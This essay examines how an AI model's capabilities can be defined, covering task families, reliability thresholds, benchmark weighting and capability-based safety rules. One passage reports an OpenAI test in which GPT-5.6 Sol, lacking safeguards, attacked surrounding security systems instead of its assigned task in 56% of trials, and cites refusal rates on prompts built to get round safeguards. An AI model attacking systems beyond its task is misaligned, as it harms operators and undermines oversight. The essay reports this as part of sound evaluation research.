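# Can an AI model's capability be defined by the tasks it can do?

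## What does it mean to say that a model can do something?

A capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is something the model can do, such as adding numbers, summarising a contract or finding a flaw in a program. Developers advertise capabilities, researchers test for them, and some companies and governments now base safety duties on them. Most of the discussion concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The meaning of "can" in these claims is not well settled. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) observed that people in the field constantly talk about capabilities but leave the notion unexamined. One possible answer is that a capability is the ability to do most tasks of a given form. Whether that answer is right depends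 on several things that people do not usually distinguish when they talk about abilities.

### One claim about addition

The claim "this model can add three-digit numbers" describes a general ability rather than predicting the model's next answer. "Jian can hit a home run" differs from "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" in the same way, to use an example from Harding and Sharadin. The claim doesn't specify which sums the speaker has in mind, how often the model gets them right, what exactly it receives as input, or how many tries it has, though any of these can change whether the claim is true.

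A model that adds three-digit numbers column by column and drops every carry would get 123 + 456 right, but it would give 324 for 178 + 256, where the answer is 434. There are 900 three-digit numbers and so 810,000 ordered pairs to add. The model would be right on 108,900 of them, or about 13%. A tester who happened to pick only sums without a carry would find no errors.

A *task* is one problem put to a model, together with a *success rule* for judging the answer. An example is 123 + 456, with the rule that the answer must be 579. A *task family* is all the tasks of a given form, here the 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers. (Harding and Sharadin call the single problem a "query", while Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, calls it an "instance" and uses "task" for the whole family.) Burden also distinguishes the family from the probability distribution over it, since some members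 come up more often than others or matter more. The sums a shop's till computes, for example, are not a random sample of the 810,000. A system can also do well overall and still fail strangely on particular tasks. Burden asks whether Deep Blue, the chess computer, would count as good at chess if it could beat a world champion and still lose to an amateur.

Even for addition, someone has to decide whether the success rule accepts "five hundred and seventy-nine" as well as "579". Harding and Sharadin mention a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between two updates. The model had changed how it formatted its code, and the success rule didn't allow for the new format.

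Whether a model can do a task also depends on how often it succeeds. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same model may get a sum right on one attempt and wrong on the next. "Can" should therefore mean more than having some chance of success. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with an imaginary model named UNIFORM, which ignores its input and draws every piece of its output at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM has a minute chance of printing 579 after 123 + 456, but nobody would say that it can add. The number of attempts matters too. If a model is right half the time on a given sum, and its attempts are independent, five attempts will include at least one right answer about 97% of the time. A tester who counts the best of five will therefore report a far stronger model than one who counts only the first answer.

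The wording of the question also matters. A model receives the numbers to be added inside a text, the *prompt*, such as "What is 123 + 456?", which can be worded in endless ways. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites several studies in which paraphrasing the questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, shifted scores drastically.

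The *background conditions* of a test are everything about it other than the model and the task, including the prompt, the number of attempts, the method of choosing words and any tools, such as a calculator. *Elicitation* is the search for background conditions, or a small amount of further training, that make the model perform as well as it can. For example, a tester might find that the model adds better when the prompt asks it to write out the carries.

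A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks with a way of scoring the results, for instance a thousand three-digit sums and the percentage that the model gets right. Researchers often report these scores as though they were capabilities, but Kearns objects that the two can differ. Users care less about how a model does on a particular set of mathematics problems than about whether it can do the mathematics in their tax return, which is not in the set. A score is also hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were. Burden notes that a system that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50%, but that neither is much good if the test consisted of trivially easy cases.

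### What counts as the model

"The model" is also ambiguous. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called *weights*. The weights and the network's architecture together determine how the system turns an input into a score for every possible next *token*, which is a word or a fragment of one. Harding and Sharadin use "model" only for this core. Their background conditions include the component that cuts text into tokens, the procedure that picks the next token from the scores, any instructions a developer inserts before the user's first message, the filters on inputs and outputs, and any outside program that runs code the model has written. People who buy a finished product usually use "model" to mean the core and these components together.

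What a claim about a model's ability means depends on whether "the model" is the weights alone or the weights together with their tools. Suppose a set of weights, given a plain prompt, gets 70% of three-digit sums right without tools and nearly all of them right with a calculator, even though the weights haven't been retrained. By any ordinary standard, the weights and calculator together can now add three-digit numbers. Whether the weights alone can do so is as doubtful as before, because the skill they contribute to the better result is calling the calculator at the right moment and copying the figures correctly, rather than adding.

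Harding and Sharadin regard the model's boundary as largely conventional, and they suggest treating a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same across all evaluations. By this rule, a very elaborate system, such as one that chains together many calls to a language model, may deserve to count as a new model. The narrow reading makes it clear that someone chose the prompts and tools. It also suits safety questions, because a person who obtains the weights can remove the developer's filters and add other tools.

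### Duties that depend on capabilities

How we decide what a model can do has practical consequences. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's policy for models that could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the policy as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The policy sets capability thresholds in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in the improvement of AI by AI. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold, and while it is still developing one that reaches the Critical threshold.

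The thresholds are defined by what a model "can" do. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, among other possibilities, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The 2025 text refers to "a tool-augmented model". When OpenAI restated the threshold in August and September 2026, it wrote only "model", though its plain-language version in September added "with the right tools and access". Applying a rule that can delay a product therefore requires deciding what counts as the model.

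On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for an unreleased model, Astra, and was pausing internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Being unable to show that the capability was absent was enough reason for the pause. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and had delayed parts of its development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It released the model two days later with added protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

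The September verdict went beyond the test results behind it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, the possibility that test material had entered the training data, so it built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also set the model to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working chains of attack against both. These results are strong evidence, but extending them to "many hardened real-world critical systems" still required judgment. The framework openly allows for such judgment, based on all the evidence. OpenAI added that the benchmark results reflect a special form of access for cybersecurity work, not the configuration that ordinary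 users get.

Legislators have taken the same approach. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", judged by technical tools that include benchmarks. Providers of these models have additional obligations under Article 55, and the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's code of practice is only for them. The European Commission's *Recital 111* explains that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown. This standard does not specify any tasks, which is perhaps why the Act also presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary steps of computer arithmetic. A developer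 can count these without testing the model.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability differs from a *propensity*, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way. A model may add three-digit numbers flawlessly and still tend to invent a total when one of the figures is missing. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to jobs but has a bias about age or gender. The bias makes its assignments unfair or wasteful, although it can produce the best ones when age and gender are not factors.

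In the standard statistical models of testing, more of a capability always raises the chance of success, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option pays best on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless system goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the $10, though both may be able to do the multiplication. To measure such tendencies, the researchers wrote easy questions, so that wrong answers would reflect propensity rather than inability, and pushed models from six families in either direction. Their four test cases included risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and combining propensities with capabilities gave better predictions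 than using either alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to further traits.

A model can be better at hacking than another model but less inclined to attack systems outside its task. OpenAI built a test around the hardest tasks in a hacking evaluation, with bait that allowed a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, took the bait in 56% of the tests, while Astra, the more capable hacker, never did. Refusal rates also measure a model's inclination rather than its capability. On prompts designed to get round safeguards against hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Users can use these rates to predict how the product will behave, but a model that refuses to do something may be entirely able to do it. The *Preparedness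 Framework* therefore calls for capability tests to use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds.

The European code of practice now requires providers looking for sources of risk to examine a model's propensities, such as a tendency to state falsehoods as fact, as well as its capabilities, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

### Most tasks of a given form

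On this proposal, a capability is the ability to do most tasks of a given form, so a model can add three-digit numbers if it solves most three-digit addition problems under stated background conditions. Harding and Sharadin consider a very similar test, on which a model has an ability if it succeeds on enough varied problems under fixed conditions. They accept that some such reliability is necessary but deny that it is sufficient, partly because a model may fail under one set of conditions and succeed under another, and partly because it may produce right answers for the wrong reasons.

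The definition leaves "most" and "form" unclear. Getting 51% of sums right is not good enough for bookkeeping, while for a dangerous ability, as Harding and Sharadin remark, a single success may be cause for concern. It is also unclear whether a sum in a story about apples has the same form as 123 + 456. Elicitation raises another problem, because a model may fail most sums with one prompt and pass most with another, and one then has to decide whether it had the capability all along. The definition may also be of limited help in predicting failures. Someone who knows that a model succeeds on 95% of a family of tasks may still not know which tasks it fails, and that may be what they most need to know before relying on its next answer.

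## How can "most tasks of a given form" be written as a formula?

The phrase "most tasks of a given form" doesn't specify how reliably a model must succeed on a single task to count as able to do it, or what fraction of these tasks it must be able to do. A formula makes both numbers explicit, along with some choices that are otherwise easy to overlook.

Let T be the task family, for example the 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, and let t be any task in it. A *task distribution*, written μ, gives each task a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If every sum counts equally, each has a weight of 1/810,000. The *success probability* p(t) is the chance that the model succeeds on t in one attempt under fixed background conditions. For the model that drops every carry, p(t) is 1 on the sums without a carry and 0 on the rest.

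Now choose a level of reliability, ρ (rho), at which the model counts as able to do a single task. Collect the tasks on which p(t) is at least ρ and add up their weights. The total is the *qualifying share* of the family. Lastly, choose δ (delta), the largest share of the family that the model may fail to qualify on. The model has the *threshold capability* if

μ({t ∈ T : p(t) ≥ ρ}) ≥ 1 − δ

The braces enclose the set of qualifying tasks, and μ gives the total weight of that set. With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, "this model can add three-digit numbers" means that on at least 95% of the sums, by weight, the model has at least a 90% chance of giving the right answer. The carry-dropping model qualifies on only 13% of the sums, so it lacks the capability for any reasonable choice of δ. The word "most" by itself means that δ is below one half.

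### What each symbol commits a speaker to

Using T requires a way to decide whether any given problem belongs to the family, and a rule for what counts as success on it. The family may be infinite. Suppose T contains sums of all whole numbers, not just three-digit ones. A model that added perfectly up to a million digits but failed beyond that would succeed on finitely many sums and fail on infinitely many, which hardly seems a good reason to deny that it can add. Counting tasks doesn't help, and no probability distribution can give equal weight to infinitely many sums. "Most" therefore has a meaning for such a family only after someone decides how much weight to give the longer sums.

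The distribution μ represents that decision, and changing μ can change whether a model counts as capable even if the model's answers stay the same.

The notation p(t) assumes that the model has a stable chance of success on each task. A product that its developer updates every week has no single p(t), and neither does a model whose prompt the tester keeps rewriting. The notation also assumes a single attempt. If a user can try several times, the whole series can count as one attempt, but then p(t) is larger. If the developer removes the randomness by making the model always pick the highest-scoring token, p(t) is either 0 or 1 on every task, and the choice of ρ no longer matters.

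ρ and δ allow different kinds of failure. With a ρ of 0.9, the model can occasionally fail a task it usually gets right, while with a δ of 0.05, it can fail every time on 5% of the family.

### Two models with the same average

An average score does not distinguish slips from exempted tasks. Suppose that, in a family of 100 equally weighted tasks, model A always solves 80 and never solves the other 20, while model B solves each task with probability 0.8. Both models have a mean success probability of 0.8.

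| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success probability | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Qualifying share at ρ = 0.5 | 80% | 100% |
| Qualifying share at ρ = 0.9 | 80% | 0% |
| Success probability on the worst task | 0 | 0.8 |

At ρ = 0.5, model B can do every task in the family and model A can do four fifths of them. At ρ = 0.9, A can still do four fifths, but B can do none. So which model is more capable depends on how much reliability one needs.

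If we plot the qualifying share against ρ, as ρ rises from 0 to 1, A's line is flat at 80% for every ρ above zero, while B's line stays at 100% until ρ reaches 0.8 and then falls to zero. The area under such a line always equals the mean success probability, which is 0.8 for both A and B. The mean therefore summarizes the qualifying shares at all levels of ρ, but it does not show the shape of the line, which is the only difference between A's line and B's.

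The difference affects how people can use the two models. If wrong answers are easy to spot, a user of model B can try again. Two independent attempts include at least one success 96% of the time, so with a second try B qualifies on the whole family at ρ = 0.9. A second try doesn't help with model A, but somebody who knows which 20 tasks A fails can send those elsewhere and rely on A completely for the rest. This doesn't work with B, because it may fail on any task.

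A single run through the 100 tasks wouldn't reliably distinguish A from B, since A would score exactly 80 and B would usually score between 72 and 88. A second run would reveal the difference, because A would fail the same 20 tasks again, while B would fail only about four tasks both times. A benchmark that asks each question once and reports the percentage of right answers estimates the mean, but doesn't show whether the model resembles A, B or something in between.

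A mean does put some limits on the qualifying share. Call the mean m and the qualifying share s. The model succeeds at most every time on the qualifying tasks and less than ρ of the time on the others, so m cannot exceed s + (1 − s)ρ. A mean of 0.8 therefore implies that the model qualifies on at least 60% of the family at ρ = 0.5, but it implies no minimum share at ρ = 0.9, as model B illustrates. A mean of 0.99 implies a qualifying share of at least 90% at ρ = 0.9. The mean can therefore nearly replace the threshold for models that almost never fail, while the two measures differ most for models with middling success rates.

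### The worst case, and a sliding threshold

A stricter definition would require the model to reach ρ on every task in T. If every task has positive weight, this is the threshold capability with δ set to zero. It suits cases where one failure is a disaster, but it can rank models strangely. A model that always solves 99 of the 100 tasks and never solves the last scores 0 on its worst task, below model B's 0.8, though most users would prefer it to B.

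*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) rejects worst-case definitions for a related reason. The paper asks whether any coherent property corresponds to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Majumdar objects that no system can guarantee success on every task in a rich enough family, and that adding a single hostile task to the family lowers the worst case to the system's performance on that task. Both points are correct, but the second is a drawback only if one wants a graded measure of competence. For someone guarding a bank's network, one new kind of attack should change the verdict.

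Majumdar proves that, for a finite family of tasks, the lowest mean performance a system can have under any task distribution μ equals its performance on its worst task. The mean cannot be lower than the system's score on that task, and it equals that score when μ puts all its weight there. Requiring good performance in the worst case therefore amounts to not trusting any particular μ.

Majumdar also defines a measure that lies between the mean and the worst case. In the symbols used here, one fixes δ and asks for the highest level that the system reaches on at least 1 − δ of the family:

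G(δ) = the largest θ for which μ({t ∈ T : p(t) ≥ θ}) ≥ 1 − δ

Majumdar calls G(δ) "tail-robust" because a small tail of tasks with very poor results cannot pull it down. The threshold definition fixes both ρ and δ and returns a yes or a no. G(δ) fixes only δ and returns a number, and the threshold definition gives a yes exactly when that number is at least ρ. For model B, G(δ) is 0.8 for every δ. For model A, it is 0 when δ is 0.1 and jumps to 1 when δ reaches 0.2, which is enough to exempt all 20 hopeless tasks. When G(δ) jumps like this, the verdict depends heavily on a choice of δ that looks arbitrary, which is a good reason to report results for several values.

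Majumdar's formula is a little more general, because it uses a performance score in place of p(t). The score is typically the average credit that the system earns on a task within a budget of computing, memory, time and tools. It equals p(t) when credit is all or nothing. If partial credit is possible, a system that always earns 60 marks out of 100 gets the same score as one that earns full marks 60% of the time and nothing otherwise, so some of the trouble with averages also arises within a single task.

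The first of Majumdar's nine axioms for AGI, "Breadth", has the same form as the threshold definition, with a performance level in place of ρ and a permitted share of failures in place of δ. The other axioms include learning within a task, benefiting from earlier tasks, using tools, and accurately estimating one's own chance of success. Under these axioms, doing most of a broad range of tasks is necessary for general intelligence but far from sufficient.

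### A definition wide enough to include all of these

The mean, the threshold and the worst case all depend on how the model responds to each task in the family. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, treat the model as a fixed black box whose answers may vary from one attempt to the next. For each task, the possible results and their probabilities form a distribution. They define a capability with respect to a family as any *functional* of these distributions, meaning any rule that takes the whole collection of them and returns a value, without depending on anything else about the model.

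Their vocabulary needs some translation. An "item" in their sense is a single question, prompt or situation, and a "task" is a probability distribution over items together with a judge, which turns the model's output into a result such as pass or fail. An item with a judge attached is thus what the word "task" has meant so far. In their example of addition the two senses of "task" coincide, because each of their tasks consists of one pair of numbers with all the probability on it. The judge returns 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average result on a pair is 1 − p(t). But their "task" can also be as large as everything that a system meets in one environment, for instance all the sums that come up at a shop's till, in proportion to their frequency. That would be a task family with a distribution μ in the present terms. (They also use the letter μ, with a subscript, for a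 model's average loss on a task, not for the weights.)

Their wider sense of "task" helps with the wording of questions. Suppose a model always gives the right total for 123 + 456 under half of the possible wordings and always gives a wrong one under the other half. If the tester fixes the wording as a background condition, p(t) is 1 or 0, depending on which wording is chosen. If the wording is part of the lottery, so that each attempt draws one at random, p(t) is 0.5. Either treatment is acceptable, but a model can qualify at ρ = 0.9 under one and fail under the other, so anyone making a claim about its capability has to specify which treatment they mean.

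The threshold capability fits Wu and colleagues' definition. It takes the success probability from each distribution, adds up the weights of the tasks whose probability is at least ρ, and returns "yes" if the total is at least 1 − δ. Wu and colleagues' own examples are the *risk profile*, which lists the model's average loss on every task, and the *worst-case risk*, the largest loss on that list. The mean and the threshold both condense the risk profile.

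This definition is so general that it excludes very little. It counts the difference between a model's success rates on 123 + 456 and on 124 + 456 as a capability, and even a rule that returns the number 7 for every model. Wu and colleagues need this breadth because they want to know which properties a tester could establish from a limited number of trials, and some of their theorems give discouraging results for the worst case. But the definition is incomplete as an account of what people mean by "can", because it settles what a capability may depend on without specifying which rule to use.

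The definition excludes any reference to how the model arrives at its answers. Two models with identical response distributions therefore have identical capabilities, even if one adds by carrying digits and the other looks up every total in a table. The same is true under the threshold definition.

### Earlier versions of the idea

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines a machine's intelligence as its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that a computer program could simulate and that gives rewards for the machine's actions. The formula adds up the machine's expected reward over all such environments, weighting each by 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's therefore gets about a thousandth of the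 weight.

This is a version of the mean, with a fixed preference for simplicity in place of μ. It has no counterpart to ρ or δ, and Legg and Hutter do not speak of "most" environments. A high score on their measure does not imply success in most environments. There are infinitely many environments, but a finite number of the simplest carry nearly all of the weight, so a machine could fail in all the rest and still score close to the maximum. The measure also cannot be computed exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program.

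In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objected to treating skill as intelligence. A developer can produce a high level of skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, and a chess program that plays brilliantly may be useless at everything else. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks, given its prior knowledge and experience. The formal version sets a threshold of sufficient skill for each task and averages the efficiency across tasks. ("Task" here means something like chess as a whole, which would be a family in the present terms.) This is not an objection to defining capability by a threshold, since a chess program that got all its skill from training can still play chess. But it is a reason not to infer from a long list of capabilities that a system would quickly learn something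 new.

The definition of a *t-AGI*, where t is a length of time, uses the word "most" twice. A system is a t-AGI if it outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-second AGI would have to outperform them at tasks like recognising objects in pictures, and a one-hour AGI at tasks like sitting exams and writing short articles. "Most human experts" is part of the success rule, while "most cognitive tasks" corresponds to 1 − δ. The definition includes no distribution over cognitive tasks and deliberately doesn't specify how much computing the system may use, so applying it strictly would require adding a μ and a set of background conditions.

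Another informal suggestion uses "skill" for doing well on a type of task and "capability" for something larger. To find out whether AI can do a job, one breaks the job down into types of task and checks whether AI has the skill for each. This is closer to how people talk about work, but having every skill doesn't guarantee being able to do the job. If a job has five stages and a model succeeds at each with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it will complete the whole job only 59% of the time. At ρ = 0.9, the model qualifies on every stage but not on the whole job. Majumdar avoids this problem by adding a separate axiom that a system competent at two tasks should nearly always be competent at their combination, with a moderate increase in resources. Under the threshold definition, one has to treat whole jobs as a separate family of tasks.

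### Does it have to be "most"?

Results that OpenAI released in October 2026 are a problem for any definition that relies on a majority. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that an unreleased model tried about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with progress on 372 of the problems, or about 9%, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One result was a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to exclude them. It would be absurd to say that this model cannot solve open problems in mathematics because it failed on most of them, since no mathematician has ever solved most of a list like that.

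The 9% figure depends heavily on the success rule. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. If only full solutions count, the model succeeded on about 234 problems, or 6% of the total. The true rate may also be higher than the published results suggest, because OpenAI released only the manuscripts it judged significant enough to publish, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Outsiders know how many problems are in the family but can't identify all of them without the ones the model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that OpenAI should publish those too, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos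 de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

Even a complete list would leave p(t) uncertain. The model might solve the same 372 problems every time and never any of the others, like model A. But a model with a 9.3% chance of solving each of the 4,000 problems would also be expected to solve 372 of them in one attempt each. With 50 independent attempts at each problem, this second model would solve more than 99% of them, while the first would still solve only 372. The threshold definition with one attempt and ρ = 0.5 nevertheless ranks the second model lower, because its qualifying share is zero.

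Reliability matters less here because once somebody has found and checked a proof, nobody needs to find it again. Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof, makes checking easier, and Infobae reported that about 42% of the main results came with such a check. A failed attempt wastes little by comparison. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reported that a result took on average about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of its chatbot. A payroll clerk who got 9% of the sums right would do more harm than good, because each wrong total does damage and somebody would have to redo all of them to find the right ones.

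Using any share to measure capability has a further problem, which is that the share depends on which tasks are counted. If OpenAI had also given the model 36,000 problems that were far beyond it, its success rate would have dropped below 1%, but it would have proved the same theorems. The release impresses people because of the number and importance of the problems, and neither of these is a proportion.

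This difficulty is greater for harmful abilities. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a computer system on any one attempt. It fails on nearly every system it tries, so on any ordinary reading it lacks the threshold capability. But an attacker who can make 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of breaking into at least one system. The defender needs to know whether the model can reach *any* valuable target in a realistic number of attempts. This is the opposite of the worst case, because it depends on the task on which the model does best. OpenAI's threshold for critical hacking ability is also closer to a count than to a share, since it refers to "many" hardened systems rather than to most of them.

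A defender of the threshold definition can reply that "most" is only a default, and that the numbers should depend on the purpose of the claim. For a payroll, ρ should be very close to 1 and δ very close to 0. For open problems in mathematics, success on 5% of a list may be plenty, and one successful attempt out of many may be enough. For attacks on critical systems, even a tiny share of qualifying tasks should cause alarm, so δ should be close to 1, and p(t) should cover as many attempts as an attacker could make. The formula allows all of these choices. People also adjust the standard in ordinary speech. They say that a baseball player who gets a hit in three attempts out of ten can hit, but they wouldn't say that a surgeon who succeeds that often can operate.

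This reply seems right, but it means that "Can this model do mathematics?" no longer has one answer, and two people who disagree about it may agree on every fact about the model. It also makes it tempting to choose the numbers after seeing the results. The purpose could equally well set the family instead of the threshold, by restricting it to the tasks that matter, but then the temptation is even greater. Anyone could define the family as the 372 problems on which the model made progress and report that it succeeds on all of them.

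The remedy is to fix the family of tasks, the success rule and the resources before the model attempts any tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has done this for one small family of open problems. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 significant problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them, and a system must prove or disprove each one, as stated in Lean, within a fixed budget. Solving 7 of the 68 would be about as far from "most" as OpenAI's 372 out of 4,000, but everyone could see which 61 problems the system had failed to solve.

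## Who decides which tasks belong to the form?

The formula doesn't specify the task family or the weights μ. Whoever makes the claim chooses them, and this choice can determine which of two models counts as better at addition. Suppose model A gets 90% of short sums right (both numbers are below 100) and 40% of long ones (at least one number has three digits), while model B gets 70% of both. If 80% of the sums in a test are short, A leads 80% to 70%. If only 20% are short, B leads 70% to 50%.

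If short sums make up a share w of the test, A's average is 40 + 50w, which equals B's 70 when w is 0.6. So A is the better adder whenever short sums make up more than 60% of the test, and nothing about the two models determines what that share should be. The result still depends on the weighting if we use a threshold. If A has a 90% chance of getting each short sum right and a 40% chance for each long one, then at ρ = 0.8 it can do most of the family only when short sums carry more than half the weight.

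Giving every sum the same weight biases the test toward long sums. Only 10,000 of the million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999 are short, so long sums make up 99% of the test and A's average falls to 40.5%. A shop that sells cheap goods would rarely see such a mixture.

This kind of reversal is possible only if each model does better than the other on some task. *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lists two benchmarks under "agentic coding", which is programming that a model carries out over many steps. On FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. On FrontierSWE v2, Astra led by 65.5% to 62.3%. Astra is ahead by a quarter of a point if the two benchmarks count equally, but Opus is ahead if FrontierCode gets more than about 54% of the weight. Claude Fable 5.2 beat both models on both benchmarks,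 so no weighting of the two scores can put it behind, although different weights for the tasks within each benchmark might.

### A capability for every model

Free choice of the family causes a worse problem than a reversal, because a family can be defined as exactly the tasks that a model solves. The model then has the corresponding capability however strict ρ and δ are. For example, a program that prints 579 whatever the question is right about all 380 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers that add up to 579. By the formula, it has the capability of solving "three-digit sums that total 579", though it cannot add.

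If any model that solves anything has some capability in this sense, then saying that a model "has a capability" means only that it solves something. A defender can correctly answer that the definition supports only claims about a named family of tasks. But such a claim is informative only if the speaker chose the family without using the results. Otherwise it amounts to "the model solves the tasks that it solves", which is true of every model and doesn't help predict whether it will solve the next task.

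Majumdar describes a similar dilemma for the idea of AGI as a universal problem solver. An unrestricted class of problems includes the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can do this for every program. If we restrict the class until success becomes possible, the content of the claim comes entirely from the restriction.

A family of tasks should be one that somebody had a use for before the model came along, such as addition, which bookkeepers have long needed. This requirement is better than asking only that the family's description not mention any model's results. That rule would exclude "the tasks this model solves" but allow "three-digit sums that total 579", a short description that refers to no model, even though nobody has needed a device for those sums.

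Even so, the same problem can belong to several useful families. For example, 123 + 456 is a sum without a carry, a three-digit sum and an arithmetic problem. The model that drops every carry can do sums without a carry but not three-digit sums in general, and a teacher would recognise both families as sensible exercises. Requiring families to be natural therefore rules out contrived ones, but it doesn't single out one family as the right one.

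Fixing the family of tasks before testing, as Epoch AI did with its problems from Erdős, prevents people from fitting the tasks to the results. But it offers less protection when people can guess the results in advance. For example, someone who has read the code of the program that prints 579 could announce the family of sums that total 579 before testing, and the program would pass an honest test.

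Earlier models' results can also shape a task family that is new to later models. The benchmark BIG-Bench Hard was drawn from an older collection of 204 tasks. According to Kearns, its designers kept 23 tasks on which no language model had outperformed the average human rater. They collected models' failures, which reverses the trick of collecting a model's successes. This is a sensible way to build a test that leaves room for improvement. But the first models' poor results on it were partly due to the selection, and are weak evidence of what share of language tasks those models could do.

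### Theorems about the weights

Majumdar proves several results about the dependence on μ, including that the same system can satisfy the axioms for AGI under one task distribution and violate them under another. The proof assumes only that the system performs better on some task than on some other. It puts all the weight first on the task the system does better, then on the one it does worse, and sets the required performance between those two levels. This argument is complete for the breadth axiom, which has the form of the threshold definition, but weaker for the others. One of them, for instance, requires practice on earlier tasks to improve performance on later ones, and nothing in the proof guarantees that improvement when all the weight is on one task.

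A further theorem concerns small changes in the weights. Majumdar measures the change by *total variation*, the largest difference between the weights that two distributions give to the same set of tasks. If the system fails at least one task in the family, a weight of η (eta) can be shifted onto that task, taken proportionally from the whole distribution. When η is greater than δ, the failures exceed the permitted share and the system no longer has the breadth that the axiom requires.

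Majumdar concludes that arbitrarily small shifts can destroy the property, but the proof doesn't establish this. It requires η to be greater than δ, so with δ = 0.05 it covers only shifts of more than five percentage points. The effect of a smaller shift depends on how close the system already is to the limit. If the tasks it fails have a total weight of f, it loses the capability only when that weight rises by more than δ − f. A model that fails 4.9% of the family, with 5% allowed, can lose the capability after a shift of just over a tenth of a point. A model that fails 1% keeps it under every distribution within four points of the original. This is a reason to report the margin by which a model passes.

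Neither proof depends on how broad the family of tasks is, so both results hold for adding three-digit numbers as well as for general intelligence. The model that drops carries counts as able to add if all the weight is on sums without a carry. Majumdar's theorem about the worst case also applies to addition.

The breadth of the family also matters because both results about changing verdicts require the system to fail at least one task, and in a narrow family it may not. A pocket calculator gets all 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers right, so it counts as able to add them however those sums are weighted. In a family wide enough to represent general intelligence, every system will fail at something, and people can always argue about how much that failure should count.

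Majumdar infers that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are "category errors" unless they specify the distribution of tasks. By the same standard, "this model can add" is undefined, yet people understand such sentences because the context makes it roughly clear which tasks are meant. A shopkeeper and a supplier of tills, for example, have similar sums in mind. AGI forecasts come with less context, so forecasters have more reason to say which tasks they mean. The theorems do not rule out such a forecast once the tasks are named.

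### Work that people already pay for

Testers can leave part of the choice to other people by drawing the tasks from real use. The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of freelance projects that clients had paid for, built by the data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes how 550 projects were collected from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and 240 of the projects were kept. Each project includes the brief, the files needed for the job, and the work that the freelancer delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. An AI agent succeeds if human judges decide that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

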